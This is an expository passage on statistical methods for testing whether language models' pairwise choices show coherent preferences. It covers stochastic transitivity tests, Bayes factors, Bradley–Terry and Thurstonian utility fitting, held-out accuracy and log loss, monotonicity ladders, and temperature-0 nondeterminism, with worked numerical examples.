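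Research on human choices shows how much the choice of statistical test matters. In 1969 Amos Tversky reported that people made intransitive choices between gambles, and hundreds of later papers cite the result. According to Regenwetter and colleagues, a 1985 reanalysis using the correct statistical distribution found that only one of Tversky's violations was significant. They applied their test of the mixture model to 107 data sets that each combined answers from different people. Twelve fell outside the model, four of them significantly, about as many as a 5% error rate would produce by chance.

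Chawla and colleagues address the problem by simulation. For each triplet, they order the options by average win rate and measure how far P(xz) falls short of the strong condition. They average the shortfalls, then fit a curve that predicts choice probability from the gap between two options' average win rates. The curve can take any shape that never falls as the gap grows. They simulate 1,000 data sets from this curve and check whether the real average shortfall is larger than the simulated ones.

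It was larger for nearly every combination of seven open-weight models and four kinds of question. In one example, OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B had to choose whom a self-driving car should sacrifice. It chose a male athlete over a male executive and the executive over an old woman, but strongly chose the old woman over the athlete.

The excess remained when Chawla and colleagues looked at each wording and option order separately. This shows that pooling different prompts didn't cause it, but fixing the order doesn't remove position bias. Suppose x, y and z have scores of 2, 1 and 0, and being listed first adds 0.8 to an option's log-odds of being chosen. If the prompts list x before y, z before y and z before x, the probabilities of choosing x over y, y over z and x over z are 0.86, 0.55 and 0.77. The strong condition fails because 0.77 is below 0.86, even though the scores are consistent. Pooling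 both orders prevents this when the bias is constant, so the pooled results are stronger evidence.

Significance is also a poor guide to the size of the excess shortfall. In the separate analyses, the typical excess shortfall ranged from 0.0002 for Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 35B on city populations to 0.092 for the Allen Institute's OLMo 3 7B on the sacrifice questions. Both are statistically significant, but only the larger would noticeably affect predictions of the model's choices.

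A test may find no violation because it has too few answers. *A Likelihood-Ratio Test for Verifying Weak Stochastic Transitivity* (Toyoda, 2026) reverses the usual procedure by assuming that weak stochastic transitivity fails and looking for evidence against that assumption. For each triplet, the method divides the likelihood of the answers under the observed shares by their likelihood under the closest probabilities that form a cycle. The test statistic is twice the logarithm of this ratio. To conclude that transitivity holds with a 5% error rate, the smallest statistic across all triplets must exceed about 4.23.

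With three options and 20 answers per pair, counts of 18, 18 and 20 for x over y, y over z and x over z give a statistic of about 28, which confirms weak stochastic transitivity. Counts of 12, 12 and 14 also fit a ranking perfectly, but the statistic is only 1.6, so a cycle remains plausible. With the same proportions, ruling out a cycle would take about 53 answers per pair.

Toyoda proves that the error rate holds for any number of options once there are enough answers per pair, and in simulations with 3, 10 and 15 options the rate stayed near 5%. However, the test requires the same number of answers for every pair, and a single triplet with two near-even pairs can prevent confirmation. The coffee drinker from the first section, who can't distinguish neighboring cups, would never pass. The method therefore suits small sets of well-separated options, but not a pool like the one in *Utility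 Engineering*.

### Bayes factors and Tversky's gambles

Song and colleagues (2025) give the most complete worked example of a transitivity test on language models. They used five sets of five gambles, three from Tversky's 1969 study and two from a later experiment with people. In one set, the chance of winning rises from 7/24 to 11/24 while the prize falls from $5.00 to $4.00. Tversky expected people's choices to form a cycle. He thought they would overlook the small difference in chance between neighboring gambles and take the larger prize, but notice the difference between the first and last gambles and choose the better chance.

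Each set has ten pairs, which Song and colleagues presented in both orders. They wrote the chance as a fraction or a percentage, and the prize as a bare number, with the word "dollars" or with a dollar sign, making six formats. Ten versions of Meta's Llama 2 and Llama 3 answered every question with ten random seeds:

10 models × 5 sets × 20 ordered pairs × 6 formats × 10 seeds = 60,000 answers.

After merging the two orders, they had 20 answers for each pair in each format. They used Bayes factors to compare weak stochastic transitivity and the mixture model each with an unconstrained model, which permits any choice probabilities. The Bayes factor is the probability of the data under the transitive model divided by their probability under the unconstrained model. A factor of 5 means that the data are five times as likely under the transitive model.

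With a uniform prior, which treats all choice probabilities as equally plausible at the start, this Bayes factor equals the share of plausible probabilities that satisfy the condition after seeing the data, divided by the share that satisfied it before. Song and colleagues treat a factor above 3.16 as substantial evidence for the transitive model, a factor below 0.316 as substantial evidence against it, and anything in between as inconclusive.

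Suppose three options form a majority cycle in which each option beats the next in 13 of 20 answers. Weak stochastic transitivity holds for 75% of the possible choice probabilities before the data are considered and for about 26% afterward. The Bayes factor is the ratio of the second figure to the first, or 0.34, which is inconclusive. If each option instead beats the next in 14 of 20 answers, the factor falls to 0.15, which counts as evidence against transitivity. An ordinary significance test would not distinguish the inconclusive case from data that clearly support transitivity, because it would not reject transitivity in either case.

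The analysis produced 600 Bayes factors, and only 11 gave substantial evidence against transitivity. Ten of these were against the mixture model and one against weak stochastic transitivity. Seven of the 11 came from the 8-billion-parameter instruction-tuned version of Llama 3, and none came from a base model. Six occurred when the prompt combined percentages with dollar signs, so the format may matter, although 11 cases are too few to be sure. Some of the other 589 Bayes factors may be inconclusive rather than evidence for transitivity.

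Song and colleagues also found that the mixture model had the best Bayes factor in most cases. This does not show that most of the language models switched between rankings, because the mixture model is more restrictive than weak stochastic transitivity and is therefore favored when the data fit both. For five options, only about 5% of possible choice probabilities satisfy the mixture model, while 12% satisfy weak stochastic transitivity, so the maximum Bayes factors are about 20 and 8.5.

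A more serious problem is that a model with no preferences can score very well. If it always picks "Gamble 1", every pair splits 10 to 10 once the researcher combines the two presentation orders. Almost all the plausible choice probabilities then satisfy the triangle inequality, so the Bayes factor for the mixture model is nearly 20, while the factor for weak stochastic transitivity is an inconclusive 1. The base models' results mostly favored the mixture model, but a reader can't tell whether that reflects coherent preferences or position bias without knowing how decisive the models' choices were. A table of choice probabilities beside the Bayes factors would show this.

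Some details of the experiment also make the small number of violations less impressive. Tversky's participants saw the chance of winning as a shaded part of a circle, which made small differences hard to judge, but a language model reads exact figures such as 29.17% and 33.33%. In one set, as Song and colleagues print it, the third gamble has both a larger prize and a better chance than the last two, so those comparisons involve no trade-off. The researchers also reset the same seeds before every question, so the random draws for different pairs are probably related, although the standard calculation treats them as independent. The published list of ten seeds repeats one number, so two of the ten runs are identical unless this is a misprint.

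Llama 2 and Llama 3 date from 2023 and 2024, so the results are a poor guide to current models. The method is still useful because it tests all the triplets in a set together, sets in advance what would count against transitivity, and separates evidence for a condition from a lack of evidence. Wasson and colleagues have since applied related conditions to moral choices.

### What each test rejects

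| Test | What a failure counts against | What a pass leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Cycle rate compared with coin flips | Nothing by itself, since close options can also produce a high rate | Whether the model has any preferences among similar options |
| Cycle rate compared with a fitted scale | Independent noise around that one scale | Whether the result would hold for other pairs or wordings |
| Weak stochastic transitivity | A single ranking behind the majority choices | How strong the preferences are, and whether there are any |
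| Moderate stochastic transitivity | A ranking that the model applies about equally reliably to near and distant options | Whether choices become more reliable as options get farther apart |
| Strong stochastic transitivity | One scale with the same kind of noise for every option | Whether the choices are just coin flips |
| Mixture model | Any set of complete rankings that the model switches between | Whether there is one ranking, several or none |

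Failing Toyoda's reversed test, unlike failing the others, is inconclusive because the data may be cyclic or merely too sparse. Passing it rules out coin flipping and, at the chosen error rate, a cycle in the majority choices.

The alphabetical program from the first section passes every test in the table, so none of them shows what a model's choices are based on. For a small set of options, it is sensible to run the weak test and the mixture test on the same answers and report the choice probabilities, so that readers can spot random choices and position bias. For a large pool, a cycle rate is more practical if the researcher draws complete triplets at random, reports close triplets separately and simulates a noisy but coherent chooser on the same questions.

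## Fitting a utility scale and scoring the fit

Transitivity tests cover options three at a time. A researcher can also test all the choices together by giving each option a number, called its utility, and checking how well these numbers predict the language model's answers. Mazeika and colleagues rely heavily on this method and treat the quality of the fit as a sign of how coherent the preferences are. Whether this interpretation is justified depends on the formula that turns utilities into choice probabilities and on how the researcher scores its predictions.

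### From utilities to choice probabilities

In a random utility model, each option's utility varies from one choice to the next, and the chooser picks the option whose utility is higher at that moment. The Thurstonian version, based on an idea the psychologist L. L. Thurstone published in 1927, assumes that the utility of option x is normally distributed with mean μ(x) and standard deviation σ(x).

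The chooser picks x over y whenever the utility of x minus the utility of y is above zero. If the two draws are independent, this difference also follows a normal distribution. Its mean is μ(x) − μ(y), and because the variances add, its standard deviation is √(σ(x)² + σ(y)²). The choice probability is therefore

P(xy) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ(x)² + σ(y)²)),

where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below t. If a horse has a mean utility of 1, a kayak has 0, and both have a standard deviation of 1, the chooser picks the horse with probability Φ(1/1.41), or 0.76.

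The Bradley–Terry model gives each option one score s and no variance:

P(xy) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(s(x) − s(y)))).

A score difference of 1 gives a probability of 0.73. This model is also a random utility model, but its noise follows a double exponential distribution, which is skewed, unlike the normal curve. Yellott (1977) examined the connection in *The relationship between Luce's Choice Axiom, Thurstone's Theory of Comparative Judgment*.

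Replacing each score with a strength v(x) = exp(s(x)) makes calculations by hand easier. The formula becomes v(x) / (v(x) + v(y)), so an option with strength 4 is chosen over one with strength 2 two thirds of the time.

### Fitting three options by hand

Maximum likelihood fitting finds the scores that make the observed answers most probable. Suppose a language model answers 30 questions about each pair, half in each order. It picks the horse 22 times against the kayak and 22 times against the $10, and it picks the kayak 22 times against the $10. The total wins are 44 for the horse, 30 for the kayak and 16 for the $10.

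For the Bradley–Terry model, the likelihood is highest when each option's predicted number of wins equals its actual number. A simple procedure finds the strengths:

1. Give every option a strength of 1.
2. For each opponent, divide the number of comparisons (30) by the sum of the two strengths. Add up the results.
3. Divide the option's total wins by that sum to get its new strength.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the ratios between the strengths stop changing.

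After one round, the strengths of the horse, the kayak and the $10 are in the ratio 2.75 : 1.88 : 1. The next two rounds give 3.50 : 2.04 : 1 and 3.76 : 2.03 : 1, and the ratios converge to 4 : 2 : 1. At these strengths, the predicted wins for the horse are 30 × 4/6 + 30 × 4/5 = 20 + 24 = 44, as required. Taking natural logarithms gives scores of 1.39, 0.69 and 0.

The fit is imperfect because it predicts counts of 20, 20 and 24 instead of the observed 22, 22 and 22. In a Bradley–Terry model, odds multiply along a chain, so if the horse beats the kayak at 2 to 1 and the kayak beats the $10 at 2 to 1, the horse must beat the $10 at 4 to 1.

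The fitted utilities depend only on each option's total wins, so very different choices can produce the same scale. Counts of 30, 30 and 14 also give totals of 44, 30 and 16, and therefore the same utilities. But the chooser with these counts takes the $10 over the horse in 16 of 30 answers, which completes a cycle that the fitted utilities can't show.

The zero of the scale is arbitrary, since adding 5 to every utility leaves the differences unchanged. A negative utility therefore doesn't mean that the chooser dislikes the option. In the Thurstonian model the unit is arbitrary too, because doubling every mean and standard deviation leaves the choice probabilities unchanged. Researchers fix both by convention, for example by giving one option a utility of 0 and another a utility of 1.

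The Bradley–Terry formula measures utility in units set by the noise in the answers, so a higher temperature can shrink the whole scale.

Firm choices can also leave an option with no best-fitting finite score. If the horse beats both alternatives in all 30 answers, raising its score always improves the fit. Best-fitting finite scores exist for all options only if a chain of wins leads from every option to every other. Chawla and colleagues restricted their human data on jokes and moral dilemmas to sets of options that meet this condition. A perfectly firm and coherent chooser never meets it. Fitting software still returns scores for such a chooser, but the distances between them depend on when the program stops or on a penalty that keeps the scores small.

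### What each model implies about transitivity

Suppose x, y and z have Bradley–Terry scores in descending order. The gap between x and z is at least as large as the gap between x and y or between y and z, so P(xz) is at least as large as P(xy) and P(yz), which is strong stochastic transitivity. The argument also works for a Thurstonian model in which every option has the same variance, because the formula then divides every gap by the same number.

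It fails when each option has its own variance, as in the model that Mazeika and colleagues used. Take three options with means of 1, 0.5 and 0 and standard deviations of 0.1, 0.1 and 3:

- P(xy) = Φ(0.5/0.14) = 0.9998
- P(yz) = Φ(0.5/3.00) = 0.57
- P(xz) = Φ(1/3.00) = 0.63

Strong stochastic transitivity would require P(xz) to be at least 0.9998. The chooser almost always takes x over y, but the utility of z varies so much that any comparison with z is close to even.

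Moderate stochastic transitivity still holds here, because 0.63 is above 0.57. It also holds for any choice of means and variances. Suppose d(x,y) is the standard deviation of the difference between x and y, and t is the smaller of the ratios (μ(x) − μ(y))/d(x,y) and (μ(y) − μ(z))/d(y,z). Then μ(x) − μ(z) is at least t × (d(x,y) + d(y,z)). Since d(x,z) is at most d(x,y) + d(y,z), the ratio (μ(x) − μ(z))/d(x,z) is at least t.

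The proof uses only the fact that d behaves like a distance, so it covers a much broader class of models. He and Natenzon (2023), in *Moderate Utility*, study the formula

P(xy) = F((u(x) − u(y)) / d(x,y)),

where u is a utility, d is any distance between options and F is an increasing function with F(−t) = 1 − F(t). They credit the formula to Henry Halff, who showed in 1976 that it implies moderate stochastic transitivity. He and Natenzon prove the converse: any choice probabilities on a finite set that are moderately transitive fit the formula for some u, d and F. (Their definition excludes a borderline case that the usual one allows, but no finite data set could tell the two apart.)

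Violations of the strong condition are common in nature. In an experiment cited by He and Natenzon, female túngara frogs chose between recorded male calls. They preferred call B to A in 63% of trials, A to C in 84%, and B to C in 69%. The 69% result violates the strong condition, which requires at least 84%, but satisfies the moderate condition, which requires at least 63%. Moderate transitivity is still demanding, since with five options it allows fewer than one in 17 of the orderings of the choice probabilities that weak transitivity allows.

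The models differ in how tightly they constrain a third probability when P(xy) is 0.8 and P(yz) is 0.7:

| Model | Assumption about the noise | P(xz) |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry | Same double exponential noise for every option | 0.90 |
| Thurstonian, equal variances | Same normal noise for every option | 0.91 |
| Thurstonian, free variances | Normal noise, with a separate variance for each option | Anything above 0.7 |

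All three models assume that the utilities are independent and that the means or scores stay the same across questions.

A Thurstonian model satisfies strong stochastic transitivity if every option has the same noise, but it can violate the condition if the variances are free. Chawla and colleagues define random utility models as having equal noise, and so write that all of them, including Thurstone's, satisfy the condition. Their finding that seven language models violate it therefore does not by itself refute the kind of free-variance model in *Utility Engineering*. One of their examples does refute it, because GPT-OSS 20B's majority choices about whom a self-driving car should sacrifice formed a cycle, which no set of variances can reproduce.

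The independence assumption can also cause a poor fit. In the earlier small-improvement example, the horse and the kayak are each chosen half the time. Adding $50 to either one makes it the choice 95% of the time over the same item without the money, but only 52% of the time over the other item. The 95% rates imply that the utilities of all four options vary little compared with the value of $50, while the 52% rates imply that at least one varies a lot. No Thurstonian model with independent utilities can fit both, even though the choices are moderately transitive. A model would fit if the utilities of the two kayak options rose and fell together, and likewise those of the two horse options.

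However, Yeshwanth Cherapanamjeri and colleagues proved that two-way forced choices alone can't show how the utilities are correlated, while rankings of three options can, according to MIT News' *When it comes to predicting people’s preferences, it pays to consider “the power of three”*. Researchers who ask only about pairs have to assume a correlation, usually zero.

Free variances also make it easier for a model to fit the data. With three options, the free-variance Thurstonian model has four free parameters (three means and three variances, less the arbitrary zero and unit) for three choice probabilities. Apart from borderline cases, it can match any probabilities that satisfy the moderate condition. With 500 outcomes, it has 998 free parameters, which Mazeika and colleagues fitted to 8,965 pairs, or about nine pairs per parameter. Some of the fit could still come from matching noise,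 so the researcher has to test the scale on pairs not used in the fitting.

### What held-out accuracy measures

Mazeika and colleagues calculate held-out accuracy on pairs that were not used to fit the utilities. For each pair, they reduce the language model's answers to a single winner, then check whether that winner has the higher fitted utility.

Like a cycle rate, this score depends heavily on how far apart the options are. Take the Thurstonian choosers from the previous section, with normally distributed mean utilities (standard deviation s) and a variance of 1 for each option. The true scale predicts a single answer correctly with probability

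1/2 + arctan(s)/π.

This gives an accuracy of 75% when s is 1, 85% when it is 2 and 94% when it is 5. The three choosers are equally coherent and differ only in the spread of their utilities. So the average accuracy of 94.4% in a 2026 replication of the method doesn't mean that preferences are 94.4% coherent.

Taking the majority of 20 answers removes some of the noise, but it also discards the size of the majority, so a pair that splits 11 to 9 counts as much as one that splits 20 to 0. If the scale predicts a probability of 0.51 and the true probability is 0.99, the prediction still counts as correct. Accuracy tests only the order of the fitted utilities, so doubling all the gaps between them would not change it.

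When two options are nearly tied, the majority label depends partly on chance, so even a scale with the correct order will mispredict some labels. Accuracy can also depend on how the researcher counts even splits. Suppose 10 of 100 test pairs split evenly and the scale predicts 88 of the other 90 correctly. The accuracy is 98% if the researcher drops the even splits, 93% if each counts as half correct, and 88% if each counts as an error.

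The choice of test pairs can change the result even more. The chooser with s = 5 gives 94% accuracy on random pairs but only about 62% on the 10% of pairs with the closest utilities. Adaptively chosen pairs tend to be close, so accuracy on them would be far lower than on a random sample like the one Mazeika and colleagues used.

Pseudolabels are the fitted model's own predictions, so including them in the test set checks the scale against itself and gives an accuracy close to 100%. Including them only in the fitting data doesn't inflate the accuracy so directly, but it makes the fit more certain than the evidence justifies. With 500 outcomes, the main procedure leaves 115,785 pairs unasked. If the predictions for about half of these were confident enough to use as pseudolabels, pseudolabels would outnumber real pairs by more than six to one. A researcher should fit the scale without pseudolabels,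 or at least report the results with and without them.

### Two choosers with the same accuracy

A coherent chooser and a cyclic one can have the same accuracy on single answers, even though this measure takes the size of each majority into account. The coherent chooser in this table is the steady one from the worked example. The cyclic chooser prefers the horse to the kayak and the kayak to the $10 more firmly than the steady chooser does, but it leans toward the $10 over the horse.

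| | Steady chooser | Cyclic chooser |
|---|---|---|
| Horse over kayak | 22 of 30 | 26 of 30 |
| Kayak over $10 | 22 of 30 | 26 of 30 |
| Horse over $10 | 22 of 30 | 14 of 30 |
| Order of the fitted scores | Horse, kayak, $10 | Horse, kayak, $10 |
| Accuracy on single answers | 73% | 73% |
| Highest possible accuracy | 73% | 76% |
| Log loss of the fitted scale | 0.591 | 0.642 |
| Log loss with a separate probability for each pair | 0.580 | 0.492 |

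For simplicity, the table assumes that new answers would split in the same proportions. In both cases, the fitted scale predicts 66 of 90 answers correctly. The cyclic chooser's firmer preferences in two pairs make up for the wrong prediction in the third. Even the best possible predictor, which would predict the $10 over the horse, would get only two more of the 90 answers right.

Majority labels would separate these two choosers, since the scale predicts all three winners for the steady chooser and two of three for the cyclic one. But majority labels fail in other cases, such as when a coherent chooser has many near-ties.

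### Better ways to score the fit

Log loss uses the predicted probabilities instead of just the predicted winners. It is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the scale assigned to the answer the language model actually chose. Predicting 0.5 every time gives a log loss of 0.693. A prediction of 0.99 has a loss of 0.01 if it is right but 4.61 if it is wrong, so log loss penalizes confident errors heavily. In the table, the cyclic chooser has a worse log loss, although the accuracies are equal.

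A calibration check shows where the predictions go wrong. Among pairs with a predicted probability near 0.8, the language model should choose the favored option about 80% of the time. For the cyclic chooser, the scale predicts 61% for both the horse over the kayak and the kayak over the $10, but the actual rate for each is 87%. It predicts 72% for the horse over the $10, but the actual rate is 47%. In a large pool, errors in opposite directions can cancel within a group of pairs, so good calibration doesn't guarantee that the individual predictions are right.

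Asking every question again shows how much of a scale's remaining error is due to chance, which no scale could predict. Suppose two choosers have fitted scales that each match 90% of the majority labels. One is coherent but exactly indifferent in 20% of pairs, and half of those labels contradict the scale by chance. The other always answers firmly, but 10% of its choices contradict the scale. If the researcher repeats every question and breaks even splits at random, the new labels match the old ones 90% of the time for the indifferent chooser and 100% for the firm one. The scale has therefore captured everything predictable about the indifferent chooser but missed a stable part of the firm chooser's behavior.

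It also helps to know how well a scale would do without the information of interest, which *Incoherent Values?* estimates by shuffling labels. The paper uses seven versions of each of 100 outcomes, ordered from worst to best, and has language models compare every version with 30 fixed outcomes. For each set of seven versions, it fits a statistical model to 80% of the combinations of version and fixed outcome and predicts the answers to the rest. It scores the predictions by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen answer in favor of the version receives a higher prediction than a randomly chosen answer against it.

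The average AUC was 91.8%. The right baseline is 66.4%, the average when the researchers shuffled the version labels 200 times and refitted the model each time. This is higher than the 50% expected from random guessing because some of the fixed outcomes are easier to beat than others, and the model could still fit those differences after the labels were shuffled.

For a large pool of outcomes, a researcher could build a similar baseline by sorting the outcomes into broad categories, shuffling the fitted utilities within each category and measuring the accuracy again. The drop in accuracy shows how much the scale captures beyond the categories. For the chooser that only distinguishes gifts from disasters, accuracy on single answers would stay at about 75%. For a chooser with a firm ranking of all 500 outcomes that puts every gift above every disaster, it would fall from 100% to about 75%.

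None of these scores directly compares a single scale with an account that permits cycles. For pairs the researcher has already asked about, the simplest such account gives every pair its own probability. In the table, this improves the log loss by 0.011 for the steady chooser and by 0.150 for the cyclic one. A standard test multiplies the improvement by twice the number of answers, which gives 2.0 and 27.1. Values above 3.84 are significant at the 5% level here, so the test rejects a single scale only for the cyclic chooser.

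This comparison is necessary because log loss alone can miss a cycle. The counts of 30, 30 and 14 from the worked example give the same Bradley–Terry scores and the same log loss, 0.591, as counts of 22, 22 and 22. When each pair has its own probability, the log loss for 30, 30 and 14 drops to 0.230.

Fitting a separate probability for each pair can't predict choices between pairs the researcher hasn't asked about, so a test on unseen pairs needs a model with more structure. One such model gives each option two extra numbers, a and b, and adds a(x)b(y) − a(y)b(x) to the log-odds of choosing x over y. This term can represent cycles like rock, paper, scissors. If it improves predictions for unseen pairs, the cycles are systematic, not just noise.

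Chawla and colleagues compared a single Bradley–Terry scale with a mixture of several, which can produce cycles. They divided the pairs into five groups, held out all the answers for one group at a time, and scored the predicted probabilities by their squared error. The mixture matched or outperformed the single scale in most cases. Holding out whole pairs matters because a flexible model could otherwise succeed by memorizing pairs that appear in both the fitting and test data.

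### Do utility representations come cheap?

Philosophers have argued that fitting a utility function to choices proves little. *Incoherent Values?* attributes this objection to *Duty and knowledge* (Isaacs, 2014) and summarizes it as the claim that one can always fit a utility to a set of pairwise choices.

No utility function can represent a preference cycle, so it is not strictly true that one can represent any set of choices. But the claim holds in at least two looser senses. First, a fitting program will return best-fitting utilities for any data, including coin flips, so the existence of a fitted scale is not evidence of preferences. Second, someone defending the chooser as coherent could describe the options more finely. If "a horse when the alternative is a kayak" and "a horse when the alternative is $10" count as different options, each option appears in only one pair, and a utility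 function can represent any set of choices.

Predicting unseen pairs tests whether fitted utilities capture a pattern that extends beyond the choices used to fit them. A fitting program will return utilities even if each pair's winner was chosen at random and then kept fixed, but those utilities will predict only about half of the unseen pairs correctly. Utilities do no better when options are described so finely that every unseen pair contains options with no fitted utility.

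Predicting choices on unseen pairs tests a scale because the predictions could be wrong. A scale that succeeds also summarizes the choices compactly. With 500 outcomes, recording an arbitrary winner for each pair takes 124,750 yes-or-no entries, while a ranking takes only about 3,800. If the ranking predicts most of the choices, they have a structure that arbitrary choices lack.

*Incoherent Values?* argues that the real test is whether preferences extend to new cases, so it changes the outcomes themselves. New pairs can consist entirely of familiar outcomes. A scale that assigns a separate number to each outcome cannot predict preferences about an outcome outside the pool.

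A researcher can predict utilities from features of the outcomes. Mazeika and colleagues trained linear probes, simple formulas that estimate an outcome's mean utility and variance from the language model's internal activations while it processes the text. In larger models, the probes were nearly as accurate as utilities fitted separately for each outcome. A probe can also assign a utility to an outcome it wasn't trained on, so a researcher could hold out whole outcomes as well as pairs.

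Predictions can be good even when a model often ranks neighboring versions of an outcome inconsistently, because the broad trend can be enough to predict many answers. In *Incoherent Values?*, the base version of GLM-4.5 had an AUC of 79.4%, and the order of the versions significantly improved the predictions for 99 of the 100 outcomes. Yet only 10.1% of its comparisons had a choice probability that never fell as the outcome got better.

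If a fitted scale predicts a language model's choices on unseen pairs well, judged against a suitable baseline and a ceiling set by how consistently the model answers repeated questions, that is good evidence that one ordering accounts for most of its choices in that pool of outcomes. The ordering may still not reflect what the outcomes mean, since the alphabetical program from the first section would also pass a test on unseen pairs, and even on new outcomes.

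## Whether better versions of an option win more often

A utility scale can rank outcomes in any order, so the alphabetical program from the first section fits one perfectly.

A monotonicity test checks whether improving an option in the respect that makes it desirable leads it to win at least as often against the same rival. A model with a complete and transitive ranking can still fail, because the researcher decides which version is better before seeing any choices. The small-improvement test is stricter because it requires the improvement to break a tie.

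The easiest version compares the better option directly with the worse one. Buchanan and Foster used pairs of investments in which one had a higher expected return and less risk, and all 12 models they tested scored a perfect 1.000. A harder version compares each option with a third and checks whether the results agree.

### Building the ladders

In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar ran the harder version on a large scale. They started with the outcomes from *Utility Engineering* and removed those they could not strengthen or weaken by degrees, such as jobs, sums of money and the abolition of the Electoral College. For each remaining outcome, Claude Opus 4.6 identified a property that makes the outcome more or less desirable, then wrote three worse and three better versions. The seven versions form a ladder, with the original as step 4.

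In one ladder, the original is "A human is happy for ten minutes." Step 1 describes a flicker of contentment, and step 7 describes greater happiness than the person has ever felt.

Human reviewers picked out 35 ladders for revision. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then checked all 146 in three ways:

| Check | A ladder stays if | Ladders kept |
|---|---|---|
| Direct pairs | GPT-5.5 picks the better version in at least 95% of 42 questions | 123 |
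| Property | fewer than four of the six neighboring pairs clearly change something besides the property | 124 |
| Ranking | GPT-5.5 sorts all seven versions into exactly the intended order | 109 |
| All three | | 100 |

The researchers compared every step of the 100 ladders with the same 30 rival outcomes, asking about each pair ten times in each order at temperature 0. For each ladder and rival, this gives a curve of seven win rates, one per step, so each model has 3,000 curves. The researchers tested 16 model configurations, counting a model with reasoning on and off as two.

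### Four ways to score a curve

Suppose the seven steps of a ladder win 2, 4, 7, 10, 13, 15 and 18 of 20 answers against some rival. Ajayi and colleagues score such curves in four ways:

- Strict monotonicity is the share of curves that never fall. This curve passes. If step 5 won 9 times instead of 13, the curve would fail, because step 4 won 10.
- Isotonic R² measures how closely the best-fitting monotone curve matches the data. For the failing curve it is still 0.997. The researchers fit one rising and one falling curve and keep the better result, so a model that always prefers the worse version can score a perfect 1.
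- The Jonckheere–Terpstra test looks for a rising trend across the individual answers. It can detect one even if the curve has dips.
- Held-out prediction, described in the previous section, measures whether knowing the step helps to predict unseen answers.

The averages look very different from each other:

| Measure | Average |
|---|---|
| Accuracy when a model compares two steps of a ladder directly | 97.3% |
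| Isotonic R² | 0.932 |
| Curves with a significant rising trend | 77.2% |
| Strict monotonicity | 59.5% |

Ajayi and colleagues conclude that the models respond to how good an outcome is but lack the consistent order that coherence requires.

Part of the gap between 97.3% and 59.5% comes from the scoring. The first figure is an average over single answers, while the second requires all six neighboring comparisons in a ladder to be correct. If dips were independent, a dip in only about 8% of neighboring pairs would lower strict monotonicity to 59.5%. The direct comparisons give a similar result under an all-or-nothing rule, with models answering all 42 direct questions correctly for 817 of 1,500 ladders (54%) across the 15 configurations with data.

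The strict test also passes any flat curve. The alphabetical program would always choose "1 alligator is saved from death" over the happiness ladder, because digits sort before letters, and it would always choose the ladder over "You receive a kayak". Both flat curves pass, although the program gets only 11 of the 21 direct comparisons right. Real models produce flat curves too. With reasoning on, Opus 4.6 had the highest strict monotonicity, 80.1%, but only 58.0% of its curves had a significant rising trend, so at least 22% passed without one.

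A flat curve can be reasonable, since perhaps no amount of happiness for ten minutes outweighs a cure for cancer, but it can also mean that the model ignored the improvement. In *Can LLMs make trade-offs involving stipulated pain and pleasure states?* (2024), models played a game in which one move earned the most points and another came with a stated amount of pleasure. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro and PaLM 2 took the points almost every time, however intense the pleasure. These choices do not show whether the models weighed the pleasure and found it too small or ignored it. A researcher can avoid much of this ambiguity by using rival options that the model picks over the worst version but not over the best.

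### How often a coherent chooser would fail

A coherent chooser whose answers vary can also fail the strict test. Suppose two neighboring steps each have a true win rate of 50%, and the researcher collects 20 independent answers for each. The steps will have the same number of wins about 12.5% of the time. The remaining cases split evenly, so the higher step will have fewer wins about 44% of the time.

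The observed curve can often fail even when the true win rate rises clearly at every step. With true win rates of 10%, 20%, 35%, 50%, 65%, 75% and 90%, and 20 independent answers per step, it would pass only about 40% of the time. A chooser with a true rate of 50% at every step would pass about 0.2% of the time, and one that never varies its answer would always pass.

Ajayi and colleagues define a check for noise but do not report its results. The check redraws the counts at random using the observed win rates, and treats a curve as genuinely non-monotone if fewer than half of the redrawn curves pass. This threshold is too strict. The curve with 2, 4, 7, 10, 13, 15 and 18 wins has no dips, but only about 40% of its redrawn versions would pass, so the check would treat it as non-monotone.

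Mikaelson, Shiller and Clatterbuck (2025), in *Beyond Mimicry*, also judge curves without a noise baseline. In their game, a model picks 1, 2 or 3 and receives that many points, but picking 3 has a consequence, such as deletion or restricted capabilities, rated from 0 to 10. They collected 50 answers at each rating from eight models in six scenarios. The rating significantly affected choices in 23 of the 48 combinations of model and scenario, but they classified 22 of the 48 as "unstable".

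A combination could be labeled "unstable" for reversing direction once. GPT-4o's choices about capability restrictions received this label even though the trend was very strong and the frequency of its most common choice varied by 90 percentage points across the ratings. A chooser whose true rates followed GPT-4o's fitted curve exactly would still show at least one reversal about two thirds of the time.

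### What changes at temperature 0

These calculations assume independent answers, but most answers in *Incoherent Values?* are not independent. At temperature 0, a fully deterministic model gives the same answer all ten times in each order, so its twenty answers contain no more information than two, and its win rate can only be 0, 0.5 or 1. If such a model has a constant position bias and one fixed utility scale that agrees with the ladder, its curves never dip.

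However, commercial servers are not fully deterministic. They process several users' prompts together, and the size of the batch can slightly change a model's raw scores (*The Token Not Taken*). *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) attributes this to rounding, which makes a sum depend on the order of its terms, and the tiny differences can flip an answer when the top two scores are close. In *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026), GPT-4o mini gave different outputs about a quarter of the time when the same prompt was repeated at temperature 0, and Llama 3.1 8B did so less than a tenth of the time. One-letter answers should vary less than longer texts, because only one token can flip. Ajayi and colleagues report that most of their win rates were close to 0 or 1.

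Random sampling is therefore a poor explanation for most of the dips, at least when the model answers without reasoning. But the exact wording of a prompt can still affect the answer when the prompt is repeated at temperature 0. A phrase in step 5 might make a particular rival slightly more attractive every time, which would be enough to change the answer when the two options are nearly tied.

The chance of a dip between two steps that are both tied with the rival depends on how the researcher measures the win rate:

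| Measurement | Chance of a dip |
|---|---|
| Exact token probabilities, with tiny wording effects | 50% |
| 20 independent answers | 44% |
| One fixed answer per order, with wording effects deciding each | 31% |
| One fixed answer per order, with no wording effects | 0% |

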